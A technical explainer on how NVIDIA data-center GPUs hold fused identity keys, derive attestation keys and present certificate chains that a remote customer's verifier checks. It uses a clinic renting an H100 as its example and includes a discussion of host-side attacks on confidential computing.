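# NVIDIA GPU device identity keys and attestation certificates

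## Why a confidential GPU needs its own identity

NVIDIA fuses a unique private cryptographic key into each Hopper and Blackwell data-center GPU at manufacture. It also issues a chain of certificates for each key, which are signed statements that together serve as evidence that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU. A customer who rents the GPU from a cloud company can use the key and certificates to check remotely what the chip is and what firmware and settings it is using. This check, called attestation, is part of confidential computing, which uses hardware protections to keep code and data secret, while in use, from the people who own and run the computer.

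A clinic might want a large language model to summarize patient notes. It has no GPUs, so it rents a server with an NVIDIA H100, a Hopper chip, from a cloud operator that it does not trust with the notes. Ordinary encryption protects the notes on their way to the server and on its disk, but not while the model processes them. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that, without further protection, prompts, generated text and model weights are readable in the server's memory and on the links between its chips. The operator's system software can read them there, and so can someone with physical access.

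CPUs had trusted execution environments (TEEs) before GPUs did. A TEE is a part of a processor that hides code and data in use from the machine's owner and operator. Intel and AMD offer TEEs as confidential virtual machines (CVMs). A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one server usually runs many of them under a hypervisor, a control program that can normally read all their memory. The CPU blocks the hypervisor from reading a CVM's memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) explains that the CPU also encrypts this memory with a temporary key unique to that CVM.

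A disk can stay outside this protected area because it only stores data, which the CVM can encrypt first. But Gu and colleagues point out that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU processes them. The clinic therefore has to trust the GPU as well as the CPU. Its CVM also has to reach the GPU over PCIe, a connection that the operator can tap. In NVIDIA's design, the driver inside the CVM and the firmware on the GPU agree on secret keys and encrypt the data they send over it.

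Encrypting the link does not prove that the device at the other end is a real GPU. The operator's software decides which device the CVM finds on the PCIe bus, so it could present a program that imitates an H100, agrees on keys as a real one would, and reads everything the CVM sends. The CPU's attestation covers the CPU and the software in the CVM, but not the GPU. The GPU therefore needs a secret that no imitation has, and a way to prove that it holds that secret.

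Before sending a note, the clinic must know more than whether the GPU is genuine. NVIDIA may have revoked a genuine GPU's certificate, for instance because someone extracted its key. Even if the certificate is valid, the GPU may run old firmware with a known vulnerability, or its confidential mode may be switched off.

Gu and colleagues measured how much that last setting matters. Their program acted as a hostile host and read, four bytes at a time, the whole 16 MB window through which a host reaches an H100's control registers. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned values, and a host in that position can also reach the GPU's memory. With the mode on, the share fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, and almost everything else came back as zero. The purpose of those 1,042 locations is not public, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell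 and Hopper GPUs*, the company's white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes a halfway setting for developers that keeps all the encryption but reopens the performance counters, from which an observer could infer what a program is doing. A clinic that checked only for encryption could not tell this setting from full confidential mode.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The clinic can learn all of this from a distance with a few standard tools of cryptography.

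A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. Comparing hashes is therefore enough to check a large piece of firmware. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of a piece of firmware, a setting or a state of the GPU.

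A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner can give to anyone. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If someone alters the message, the signature no longer matches, and nobody can make a new one without the private key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but not who the holder is or whether the message is true.

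A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person or device, and a certificate authority is an organization that issues certificates. To check the authority's signature, the clinic needs the authority's public key, which may come in another certificate signed by a higher authority. This chain ends at a root certificate, which the top authority signs with its own key. Because a root certificate proves nothing to anyone who does not already trust it, the clinic's software must hold a copy from the start, obtained by a route the cloud operator does not control.

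A dishonest operator could still record a signed report from a healthy GPU and replay it a month later. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, which the device must include in what it signs. A report with the right nonce must therefore have been signed after the nonce was generated. As Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note in *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document, the nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The device may have taken the measurements much earlier, for example when it started up.

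### The parties to an attestation

Birkholz and colleagues also define the terms that most of the industry uses for the parties involved. Each term names a role, and one organization may fill several roles.

| Role | Task | In the clinic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The rented H100; the CPU produces separate evidence for the CVM |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A program in the CVM, or an online service |
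| Relying party | Decides on the strength of the result whether to go ahead | The clinic |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce sound evidence | NVIDIA, through the GPU's certificates |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that good evidence should match | NVIDIA, through files of expected measurements |

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers its networking products, names the company as both endorser and reference value provider. NVIDIA also fits the definitions of both roles for its GPUs, since it signs both the certificates and the files of expected measurements. It can be the verifier too, if the clinic sends the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), the company's online checker. The clinic wanted to avoid trusting its cloud operator, but it still has to trust NVIDIA for the GPU and Intel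 or AMD for the CPU.

The result can reach the clinic in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows this to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier of its choosing. Either way, the relying party needs some prior reason to trust the verifier, usually a stored copy of the verifier's key.

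The same paper warns against reading too much into a manufacturer's endorsement. A company that wants only its own laptops on its network cannot rely on a test that every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer would pass. Similarly, a valid certificate chain and report show the clinic that a genuine H100 signed the report, but the clinic also needs evidence that this H100 is in the server it is renting.

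### The attacker NVIDIA designs against

A threat model lists the attacks that a system should withstand and those it leaves aside. Nertney and Mandakolathur's threat model for confidential mode includes software attacks, basic physical attacks, attacks on the cryptography, rollback of software to an older version, and rollback or replay of data. Gu and colleagues describe the same attacker more concretely, as someone who controls the server's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, can watch and alter traffic between CPU and GPU, can load different firmware onto the GPU board, and can unplug a GPU or move it from one CVM to another. In the clinic's case, this description covers the operator's administrators and anyone who has broken into their accounts.

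"Basic physical attacks" chiefly means interposers, devices that an attacker inserts into a connection to record the data passing through it. NVIDIA's stated goal is that an interposer on the PCIe bus or on the server's memory modules should reveal nothing to the attacker. On the PCIe side, the GPU uses the standard AES-GCM cipher with a 256-bit key. It attaches a tag to each message so the receiver can detect any change. It also mixes in a counter that both ends advance with every message, so a recorded message fails to decrypt if an attacker resends it. In confidential mode, the GPU also gives only general health data to the server's management processor, a small processor with wide access to the hardware, and the debugging port is off.

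The independent tests support most of this for an H100. Gu and colleagues intercepted the commands that the driver sends to the GPU's control processor and dumped the shared memory through which they pass. The contents were encrypted, but most of the accompanying bookkeeping data was not, so a hostile host could follow the status of commands and, by changing the pointers, reorder, repeat or drop them. This exposes activity patterns rather than patient notes, but it is a weakness within the scope that NVIDIA set for itself. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA. They could not reach a conclusion about the main path, which uses CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs, because NVIDIA does not publish its source code.

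Denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope. The operator can always cut the power, which interrupts the clinic's service but doesn't expose its notes. Sophisticated physical attacks include opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Excluding these physical attacks matters a good deal on the H100, because its memory holds the notes unencrypted and only the packaging keeps a probe away from them.

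Even with a valid certificate, a clean report from the GPU can be relied on only if the CPU side is also secure. The CVM holds the notes before the GPU does and has full rights to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the CVM defeats the GPU's protection too. Researchers have published several flaws in both AMD's and Intel's CVM technology.

### From Ampere to Vera Rubin

Gu and colleagues trace the idea to two earlier academic designs, Graviton (2018) and HIX (2019). But outsiders cannot change NVIDIA's chips, and Graviton's designers could test it only in emulation.

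NVIDIA's work on confidential GPUs grew out of a protected memory region for decoded Hollywood video, which most parts of the chip could not copy elsewhere. NVIDIA adapted this design for the Ampere generation as Ampere Protected Memory. One security processor could move data out of the protected region, and it encrypted the data first. This kept data secret but not code, and it did not protect the integrity of either. NVIDIA built a proof of concept, which Microsoft's Azure cloud offered in a private preview.

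The H100 was the first GPU with the full set of protections, although the engineers asked for the necessary hardware late in its development. Early access opened in July 2023, and NVIDIA announced general access on April 25, 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute*, an index of its developer posts. At that point NVIDIA supported one GPU per CVM. A later Hopper mode gives all eight GPUs of a server to a single CVM, but traffic between them over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct GPU-to-GPU connection, is unencrypted.

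Blackwell encrypts NVLink. With a suitable CPU it can also encrypt the PCIe link in hardware, which removes the detour through shared memory. Whether it encrypts the GPU's own memory is less clear. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a performance study, says it does but could not test a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode, and Nertney and Mandakolathur do not list memory encryption among the new protections. The performance loss has become small. On a server with eight B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1 to 3% in throughput for well-configured inference and 10 to 13% for training, compared with 30 to 40% for inference software with default settings. They took the security as given.

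Vera Rubin, the next generation, extends protection from a server to a rack. NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 at the CES trade show in January 2026 and has since put it into full production. VentureBeat described it as the first platform to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. As of December 2026, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin as the third supported generation, with 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their connections in one security domain. NVIDIA also offers Confidential Bare Metal, a version without virtual machines for developers who run their models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centers. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA launched it on October 21.

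Technical detail on Rubin is harder to find. The August 2025 white paper covers only Hopper and Blackwell. In April 2026, the draft list of GPUs tested for confidential containers in NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* ran from the H100 to the B300 and the RTX Pro 6000, with no Rubin entry. The fullest hint of what a rack requires comes from a June 2026 conference talk in which two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), described the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system. One difficulty they had met was binding the components together so that an attacker cannot swap one out or relay another machine's answers.

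## How the identity key is fused into the GPU and used

The device identity key (DIK) is the private key that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU. It signs a certificate for another key, the attestation key (AK), which signs the GPU's reports. The GPU derives its AK again at every full reset from a secret in the chip and the firmware it is about to run. The DIK does not encrypt the clinic's patient notes.

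### The fused key pair

A burst of current permanently alters a fuse, a microscopic link in a chip that stores one bit. A key held in fuses therefore survives power cuts and firmware updates, and the GPU's owner cannot replace it. The H100 also uses fuses for security settings. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a joint NVIDIA and Microsoft talk, mentions fuses that control debugging and determine whether the GPU refuses withdrawn firmware and whether confidential mode is available.

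The DIK belongs to a 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair, according to Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an NVIDIA white paper. In such a pair, the private key is a random whole number *d*, and the public key is a point *Q* on a standard curve:

*Q* = *d* · *G*

Here *G* is a fixed, published point, and *d* · *G* means adding *G* to itself *d* times using the curve's addition rule. Shortcuts make this fast even when *d* has more than a hundred digits. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for finding *d* from *Q*. An ordinary computer would need about 2<sup>192</sup> steps, far too many to be practical, so NVIDIA can give out *Q* freely while *d* stays in the fuses.

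Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that the public key is stored in a rewritable memory chip on the GPU board and that the driver builds the GPU's certificate from it. The cloud operator can rewrite that memory but gains nothing by doing so, because NVIDIA's signature on the certificate would not match a substituted public key.

NVIDIA's patent application *Confidential computing using parallel processors with code and data protection* (2023) describes storing the private key in a write-once block of fuses that only one security processor on the GPU can read. For Blackwell, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says that the chip never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host.

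### Reconstructing a closed design

NVIDIA publishes much less about the steps between the fuses and the first signed report. These steps involve three small processors on the H100: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and a security processor called SEC2. When a developer asked on NVIDIA's forum how SEC2 and the GPU's copy engine work together, the reply in *About CE and SEC2* was that these are internal names the company does not document further.

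Most of what outsiders know about the sequence comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They used a server with eight H100s and gave one of them to a CVM. The GPU's firmware is closed, so they studied its inputs and outputs. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, which runs inside the operating system. The team added logging to this code and recorded how the driver started each processor. For the closed CUDA software, they loaded modified libraries to observe its activity indirectly.

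They also intercepted the functions that fetch the GPU's reports and certificates, and used the certificates to check the boot order. Finally, they compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents, which are more technically detailed than the white papers but are worded broadly enough to cover many possible designs.

This method gives good evidence of what the driver and the GPU send each other, but weaker evidence of what happens inside the chip. For instance, the team's account of SEC2's duties is based largely on the patents. The team experimented only on the H100, and their findings about Blackwell come from reading the driver's code.

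### What the GPU checks as it starts

A genuine GPU running malicious firmware would still have a genuine key but could leak the notes. NVIDIA's GPUs therefore check their firmware during start-up. In secure boot, each stage verifies the signature on the next stage's code before running it. In measured boot, the GPU also records a hash of what it loads. Secure boot blocks code that NVIDIA never signed, but it can accept an old signed version with a known flaw unless NVIDIA has withdrawn it. The clinic needs the recorded hashes to tell which version is running.

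The main public source for the order on Hopper is another thread on NVIDIA's forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 … the same thing?* There, someone whom Gu and colleagues identify as an NVIDIA engineer gives the order as an external root of trust, if there is one, then the FSP, the GSP and SEC2. A root of trust is the first component in such a chain, so no earlier component checks it.

The **external root of trust** is a separate chip on the board, which Gu and colleagues identify as Microchip's CEC1736. It controls the flash memory that stores the GPU's firmware, including updates to it. The chip starts first and verifies the FSP's firmware.

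The FSP verifies the same firmware again, using code in its boot ROM, which nobody can change after manufacture. The engineer considers the external chip more fundamental because it starts first. But the FSP's check is arguably worth more to a remote customer, because the FSP is inside the GPU package, where an operator who tampers with the board cannot easily reach it.

The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power and does not depend on the server's CPU. It has finished its own secure boot by the time the driver loads, according to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, part of the Linux kernel documentation for an open-source NVIDIA GPU driver.

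The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so in the clinic's case it comes from the clinic's own CVM. A starter program called GSP-FMC, for "first mutable code", loads GSP-RM, the resource manager that controls the GPU from then on. The driver has to put both programs in unprotected server memory, where the operator can alter them. It then sends the FSP a message containing the starter program's location, a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key of about 3,000 bits and a signature.

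Gu and colleagues report that the FSP makes a private copy of the starter program and verifies the copy's signature before the program runs. If the FSP instead verified the program in shared memory and then copied it, the operator could replace it between the two steps. The starter program likewise copies the resource manager into GPU memory and verifies it there.

The RSA public key arrives in the same message as the firmware, so an attacker could sign malicious firmware with their own key and send the matching public key. To prevent this, the FSP must compare the key with something it already trusts. Chips commonly store a hash of the approved key in ROM or fuses for this purpose, but the kernel documentation does not explain how the FSP checks the key.

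**SEC2.** The engineer's sequence implies that the GSP starts SEC2, but Gu and colleagues could not observe this handoff because it happens inside the chip. The specific checks at this point are not public. Nertney gives only the general rule that NVIDIA signs all firmware on the GPU and that the GPU verifies it before running it. Once SEC2 is running, it decrypts and checks incoming data and commands and erases memory that a program no longer needs.

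### Deriving the attestation key

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, publishes a scheme called the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) for tying a device's keys to its firmware. DICE is the best public model for what the GPU does next.

A DICE chip holds a random secret, *u*, which only its earliest, unchangeable code can read. That code hashes the next piece of firmware, *F*, and combines the hash with the secret:

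*c* = KDF(*u*, H(*F*))

H is a hash function. KDF is a key derivation function, which mixes its inputs into a number that looks random and from which nobody can practically recover *u*. The chip then uses *c* as the seed for a key pair, with private key *a* and public key *A*:

(*a*, *A*) = KeyGen(*c*)

Before *F* starts, the early code locks *u* until the next reset. *F* can use what the early code passes to it, but it can't read *u*.

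Nothing in the calculation is random after manufacture, so the same chip with the same firmware gets the same key pair at every start. If someone changes one byte of *F* to make *F*′, the hash changes. The KDF then receives a different input and returns an unrelated *c*′, which leads to an unrelated key pair (*a*′, *A*′). The altered firmware cannot calculate the old key *a*, because that would require *u*. It cannot falsify its own hash either, because the early code computed the hash before the altered firmware ran.

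If an outsider made the change, secure boot should stop *F*′ from running, because NVIDIA's signature no longer matches. The derivation is more useful when NVIDIA has signed both versions. Suppose version 1 has a bug that lets an attacker steal its private key *a*. NVIDIA fixes the bug in version 2, and the updated GPU gets a new key that the attacker can't derive from the stolen one. If the GPU had a single permanent signing key, the attacker could still use the stolen key after the update.

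However, the stolen key would still be valid for version 1 on that GPU, so a verifier needs to know which firmware a key belongs to. NVIDIA documents a solution for BlueField-3, one of its networking processors. The chip creates new certificates each time it starts. These contain one hash covering the hardware configuration and the first mutable firmware, and another covering the firmware that runs afterwards.

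A new key also needs a new certificate. Encryption Consulting, a security company, describes a DICE life cycle in which every firmware update leads to a new key pair and a new certificate request. An NVIDIA GPU can avoid the request because it carries its own signing key, the DIK, which NVIDIA certifies once, at manufacture. Nertney writes that the GPU generates its AK deterministically at each full chip reset and that the DIK signs the AK's certificate. When the clinic's verifier sends a nonce, the GPU can answer with a report signed with the current AK.

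The GPU very likely uses a DICE-like design, but how closely it follows DICE is partly inference. Gu and colleagues say that it mixes a fused secret with specific firmware measurements to produce the AK, which matches the first formula. "First mutable code" is also the standard's term for the firmware that goes into the hash, and NVIDIA says that the certificate chains of its external roots of trust comply with DICE. The white paper does not name the derivation function or list the measurements that go into it, and Gu and colleagues do not specify whether the "fused secret" is the DIK itself or a separate number stored beside it.

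### Which processor holds and uses the keys

Public sources disagree about which of the three processors does the attesting.

| Source | GPU generation | Processor | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's patent application | Not specified | SEC2 | Is the only reader of the private key and signs the reports |
| NVIDIA and Microsoft's 2023 talk, as Gu and colleagues summarize it | Hopper | FSP | Sets up confidential mode and performs attestation |
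| The forum engineer | Hopper | GSP | Signs attestation messages in a separate "attestation partition" |
| Identity certificate that Gu and colleagues examined | Hopper | GSP | Its boot ROM is the component to which the certificate corresponds |

Gu and colleagues think the talk and the patents conflict probably because NVIDIA moved the work from one processor to another as its designs changed. The dates fit this explanation. The patent application goes back to a March 2022 filing. Two months later, the Japanese engineering blog post *NVIDIAがGPUのKernel Modulesを公開したので、ソースコード解析をしてみる(その4)* (vengineer, 2022) quoted a description in which SEC2 generates the reports. Microsoft was then offering the Ampere generation in preview. In the 2023 slides, the Ampere diagram shows SEC2 and a set of key fuses, while the Hopper diagrams show the FSP, the GSP and key fuses but no SEC2. According to the Linux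 kernel documentation, the boot chain also began in SEC2's ROM on Ampere and begins in the FSP on Hopper. The patent may therefore describe an arrangement that NVIDIA had already begun to replace.

Some of the disagreement may also come from treating reading the DIK, deriving the AK and signing a report as one operation, when different processors could do each. The evidence best supports the GSP as the processor that signs reports on Hopper, because the engineer was answering a question about that generation and the certificate came from a working H100. But Gu and colleagues follow the patents in saying that only SEC2 can read the DIK, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM.

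It is even less clear which processor starts the GSP on Blackwell. In the driver's code, Gu and colleagues found that from Blackwell onwards SEC2 can also start the GSP, through a process much like the one the FSP uses. They interpret this as a sign that NVIDIA is concentrating early security work in SEC2. However, the kernel documentation describes a single boot process for Hopper and Blackwell, which the FSP runs without SEC2. Both could be right if only some Blackwell products use SEC2 to start the GSP, but the driver code does not show whether a B200 in a data center is one of them.

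Gu and colleagues argue that choosing between FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security because the customer has to trust both. This is true for the clinic, which must trust all of NVIDIA's firmware anyway, but less true for someone judging how hard the DIK would be to steal. Updatable firmware that handles messages from the server all day gives an attacker much more to work with than a short ROM program that uses the key once and then locks it. NVIDIA states that firmware never has access to Blackwell's private key, which suggests that Blackwell uses the safer arrangement. If the statement is correct, a bug in updatable firmware might expose an AK but should not expose the DIK, though Gu and colleagues did not test this.

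### Where the key is generated

There are two ways to get a private key into a chip. The chip can generate the key with its own random number generator, write it to its fuses and output only the public key. No factory computer ever holds the private key this way, but the key's security depends on the random number generator of a newly made chip. With the other method, injection, a machine outside the chip generates the key and factory equipment writes it into the fuses. That machine can be carefully tested and guarded, but the private key exists outside the GPU for a time. The customer has to trust that everyone involved protected the key and then deleted it, since anyone with a copy could impersonate that GPU.

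NVIDIA has not disclosed in its white papers, talks or forum answers whether the keys for its data-center GPUs are injected or generated on the chip. The most informative sentence is in Nertney's white paper, which says that the public key is kept but "all copies of these private keys are destroyed during the manufacturing process". The word "copies" suggests that the key exists somewhere besides the fuses, which fits injection better. This is weak evidence, because a chip that generated its own key might also hold a temporary copy in working memory until it had set the fuses, and Nertney was writing a high-level overview and may not have chosen the word with this question in mind.

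NVIDIA's other statements are compatible with either method. NVIDIA says that software, firmware and the host never see the Blackwell key, but this doesn't rule out a machine at the factory that generates the key. For its network switches, NVIDIA states that only the attesting components know their identity keys. This could be true if the key never left the component, or if NVIDIA has since deleted all outside copies. The patent application says that the manufacturer may burn the key into fuses, which also doesn't establish where the key was generated.

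NVIDIA documents a method for injecting keys into Tegra, its line of processors for embedded devices. In NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning*, the device maker encrypts the fuse data on a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer for storing and using keys. The chip has the matching decryption key in its ROM, so the data stays secret even if the factory floor is poorly secured. But this process is for other companies that build devices around Tegra chips, and NVIDIA does not say that it uses anything similar for the H100 or B200.

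The clinic cannot tell by examining its GPU whether the key was generated inside it or injected, because both methods result in the same kind of public key, certificate and signature. Only NVIDIA, or an auditor with access to its production process, could show which method it used and whether any copy of the key survived.

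## The certificate chain NVIDIA issues for each GPU

The clinic's verifier checks an H100's identity using a chain of five certificates, which links NVIDIA's root certificate to the attestation key (AK) that signs the GPU's reports. The verifier already holds the root certificate. It can check each signature in turn to extend its trust in NVIDIA to a GPU it has never checked before.

### From the root to the attestation key

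Gu and colleagues intercepted the chain on a working H100 and found that two of the certificates come from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver.

| Certificate | Who signs it | What the signer vouches for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's root authority, with the key in this same certificate | Only its own key, so the verifier must trust it in advance | Driver, but the verifier uses its own copy |
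| Model | NVIDIA's root authority | The key of the authority for a GPU model | Driver |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's model authority | The key of an authority that certifies individual GPUs | Driver |
| Device identity | NVIDIA's provisioner authority | The public half of the device identity key (DIK) in one GPU | GPU |
| Attestation | The GPU, with its private DIK | The public half of the GPU's current AK | GPU |

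Gu and colleagues state who signs the root, device identity and attestation certificates. They give only the positions of the model and provisioner certificates in the chain, but these identify the signers, because the key in each certificate signs the certificate below it. The model authority's scope is less certain. Its name suggests that it covers a single GPU model, and so does the fact that NVIDIA's network switches have a product-specific authority at the same level.

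Each GPU has its own identity and attestation certificates, so it has to supply them itself. NVIDIA can ship the other three certificates to all its customers with the driver. The GPU's own certificates may be stored in the board's rewritable memory rather than on the chip, but this makes no difference to security.

NVIDIA's verification documents give no lifetimes for the identity and attestation certificates. The identity certificate has to remain valid for as long as anyone uses the GPU, unless NVIDIA issues a new certificate for the same fused key. The attestation certificate is useful only until a firmware change gives the GPU a new AK. Expiry does matter, because NVIDIA's online verifier has an error code for expired certificates. The clinic can find the date for its own GPU in the verifier's output. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results its verifiers return, includes the chain's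 expiration date in the newest version of the format.

### What a certificate contains

NVIDIA has published a full certificate for the GH100, the chip in the H100, though not one from the device chain. It appears in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for the service that answers questions about revoked certificates, and it belongs to the separate chain that NVIDIA uses for its files of expected measurements. Its format is X.509, the standard one for certificates, and its main fields are these:

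| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | NVIDIA OCSP Responder L3 GH100 002 | The holder of the key |
| Issuer | NVIDIA Reference Value L3 GH100 002 | The authority that signed the certificate |
| Validity | October 31, 2023 to October 31, 2026 | The period in which verifiers should accept it |
| Public key | 384 bits, curve P-384 | The key that the issuer vouches for |
| Signature algorithm | ECDSA with SHA-384 | How the issuer signed |
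| Basic constraints | Not a certificate authority | The key may not sign other certificates |
| Extended key usage | OCSP signing | The key may sign only answers about revocation |

The certificate also contains a short identifier for its own key and another for the issuer's key. These help a verifier find the next certificate in a chain. Because a forger can copy names and identifiers, only the signature is evidence of who issued the certificate.

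Under the standard X.509 rules, a key may sign other certificates only if the "basic constraints" field in its own certificate identifies it as a certificate authority. The DIK signs the AK's certificate, so the H100's identity certificate should identify the DIK as a certificate authority. Each GPU is in effect a certificate authority that certifies only its own AKs. Anyone who extracted the DIK could therefore certify any key as an AK of that GPU, including a key on an ordinary laptop.

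The H100's device chain very probably uses the same algorithms as the published certificate. Nertney's white paper gives the DIK's size as 384 bits. The IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a wiki page about NVIDIA's public files, reproduces a certificate for the ConnectX-7 network adapter that also uses P-384 and SHA-384. That certificate is valid for 15 years, from 2025 to the end of 2039, while the GH100 certificate is valid for three years. Neither is a device identity certificate, so the clinic can't infer the lifetime of its GPU's certificates from them.

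ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, uses the relationship *Q* = *d* · *G* between a private key *d* and its public key *Q*. To sign a certificate, the issuer first computes *z*, the SHA-384 hash of the certificate's contents. It then chooses a one-time secret number *k* and calculates the point *k* · *G*. The signature consists of two numbers:

*r* = the horizontal coordinate of *k* · *G*

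*s* = (*z* + *r* · *d*) / *k*

All the arithmetic, including the division, is modulo a fixed large prime number that belongs to the curve. The verifier knows *Q*, *z*, *r* and *s*, but not *d* or *k*. It calculates the point

*R* = (*z* / *s*) · *G* + (*r* / *s*) · *Q*

and accepts the signature if the horizontal coordinate of *R* equals *r*. This works because replacing *Q* with *d* · *G* gives *R* = ((*z* + *r* · *d*) / *s*) · *G*, and by the definition of *s* this is exactly *k* · *G*. If someone alters the certificate, *z* changes, the verifier arrives at a different point, and the check fails.

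The signer must never use the same *k* for two different messages, because anyone who saw both signatures could solve the two equations for *k* and then for *d*. This rule applies to the GPU as well as to NVIDIA's authorities, because the DIK signs a certificate for each new AK.

### Checking the chain link by link

Suppose the clinic runs NVIDIA's verifier inside its CVM. As NVIDIA's *Introduction* to this program explains, it fetches the certificates and the report through NVML, the library that software uses to query NVIDIA GPUs. It then has to establish the following:

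1. The chain has the right length. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the verifier reports an error unless it receives exactly five certificates.
2. The chain ends at the right root. The verifier discards the root certificate from the driver and substitutes its own copy.
3. NVIDIA certified the GPU. The verifier uses the provisioner's public key to check the identity certificate, the model authority's key to check the provisioner certificate, and the root key to check the model certificate.
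4. The GPU certified the AK. The verifier uses the public DIK to check the attestation certificate.
5. The certificates are still valid. The verifier checks their dates and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them.
6. The AK signed the report. The verifier uses the public AK to check the report's signature.

Gu and colleagues describe a verifier that works up from the identity certificate to the root. A correct signature on the identity certificate therefore means little at first, because the verifier can't confirm that the provisioner's key is genuine until it reaches the root. They don't list checking the AK's certificate as a separate step, but it is necessary. Without it, an operator could combine a real GPU's identity certificate with their own AK and sign any report they liked.

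The verifier replaces the supplied root certificate with its own copy of NVIDIA's because the operator could forge the entire chain. The operator could generate five key pairs on a laptop and issue five certificates with names and dates copied from NVIDIA's. Every signature would be correct, because the operator would hold every private key, so a verifier that accepted the supplied root certificate would accept the forgery. A verifier that uses its own copy rejects the chain at the model certificate, because NVIDIA's root key did not sign it.

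Gu and colleagues explain the substitution as a defense against a compromised driver. The driver runs in the clinic's own CVM, but the clinic may have started from a disk image that the operator supplied, or an attacker may have broken in later. The model and provisioner certificates also come from the driver, but the verifier doesn't need to replace them, because if a compromised driver altered either certificate, the signature on it would no longer match and, at worst, the check would fail.

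The verifier's own copy of the root certificate is a file named verifier_device_root.pem, which comes with NVIDIA's attestation software. NVIDIA advises reinstalling the software if the file is missing. Whether the clinic can trust the chain therefore depends on how the clinic obtained this software. An operator who prepared the disk image could replace the file with a forged root certificate, and the verifier would accept the matching forged chain. The clinic can prevent this by installing the software itself from a source it trusts, and by using the CPU's attestation to confirm that the CVM started from the expected image.

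### Matching the firmware identifier

The GPU derives a new AK when certain firmware changes, so the verifier also has to check that the AK belongs to the firmware described in the attestation report. It does this by comparing the firmware identifier (FWID) in a certificate with the one in the report. In the DICE scheme, an FWID is a hash of a piece of firmware. NVIDIA's online verifier returns error 4016 if the two FWIDs differ.

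NVIDIA describes that error as a mismatch with the FWID in the "Device Certificate". The FWID is probably in the attestation certificate, which the GPU signs itself, rather than in the device identity certificate, as the name might suggest. NVIDIA issues the identity certificate at the factory, so it cannot contain a hash of firmware that NVIDIA writes years later.

NVIDIA's networking products support this reading. Like the BlueField-3, the ConnectX-8 network adapter puts its FWIDs in two certificates that it creates at every start. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* also notes that the company follows an early draft of the DICE standard and puts the FWID in a field that the official registry reserves for a different kind of data. Another company's verifier, if written from the registry alone, might misread the FWID or fail to find it.

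Matching the two FWIDs prevents only some deceptions. Suppose an attacker stole firmware version 1's AK and its certificate before NVIDIA released a corrected version 2. The attacker can still use the stolen key to sign a report containing the clinic's fresh nonce and version 2's measurements. If the report contains version 2's FWID, the verifier rejects it because that FWID doesn't match the one in the certificate. But if the attacker uses version 1's FWID, the two match and the report passes this check.

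To catch this, a verifier would have to compare the FWID with both the report and a list of acceptable versions. NVIDIA describes the GPU check only as a match between the certificate and the report. For the ConnectX-7, NVIDIA provides a file of expected FWIDs on request, which would allow the stricter check. NVIDIA's GPU verifier may have some other protection against old AKs, but none appears in its list of results.

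A change in the format of those results could also mislead a customer. In version 2, a single result for the certificate chain covers five conditions: the chain is valid, it belongs to NVIDIA, it has not expired, NVIDIA has not revoked it, and the FWIDs match. Version 3 reports the FWID match separately from the chain's status. If a clinic's software moved to version 3 and checked only the chain's status, it would no longer check whether the FWIDs match. The software should also check the FWID result or require the overall result to be a success.

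### How NVIDIA issues certificates at the factory

NVIDIA documents its certificate authorities in more detail for networking products than for GPUs. The networking documents are evidence of NVIDIA's usual pattern, but they don't describe how it makes an H100.

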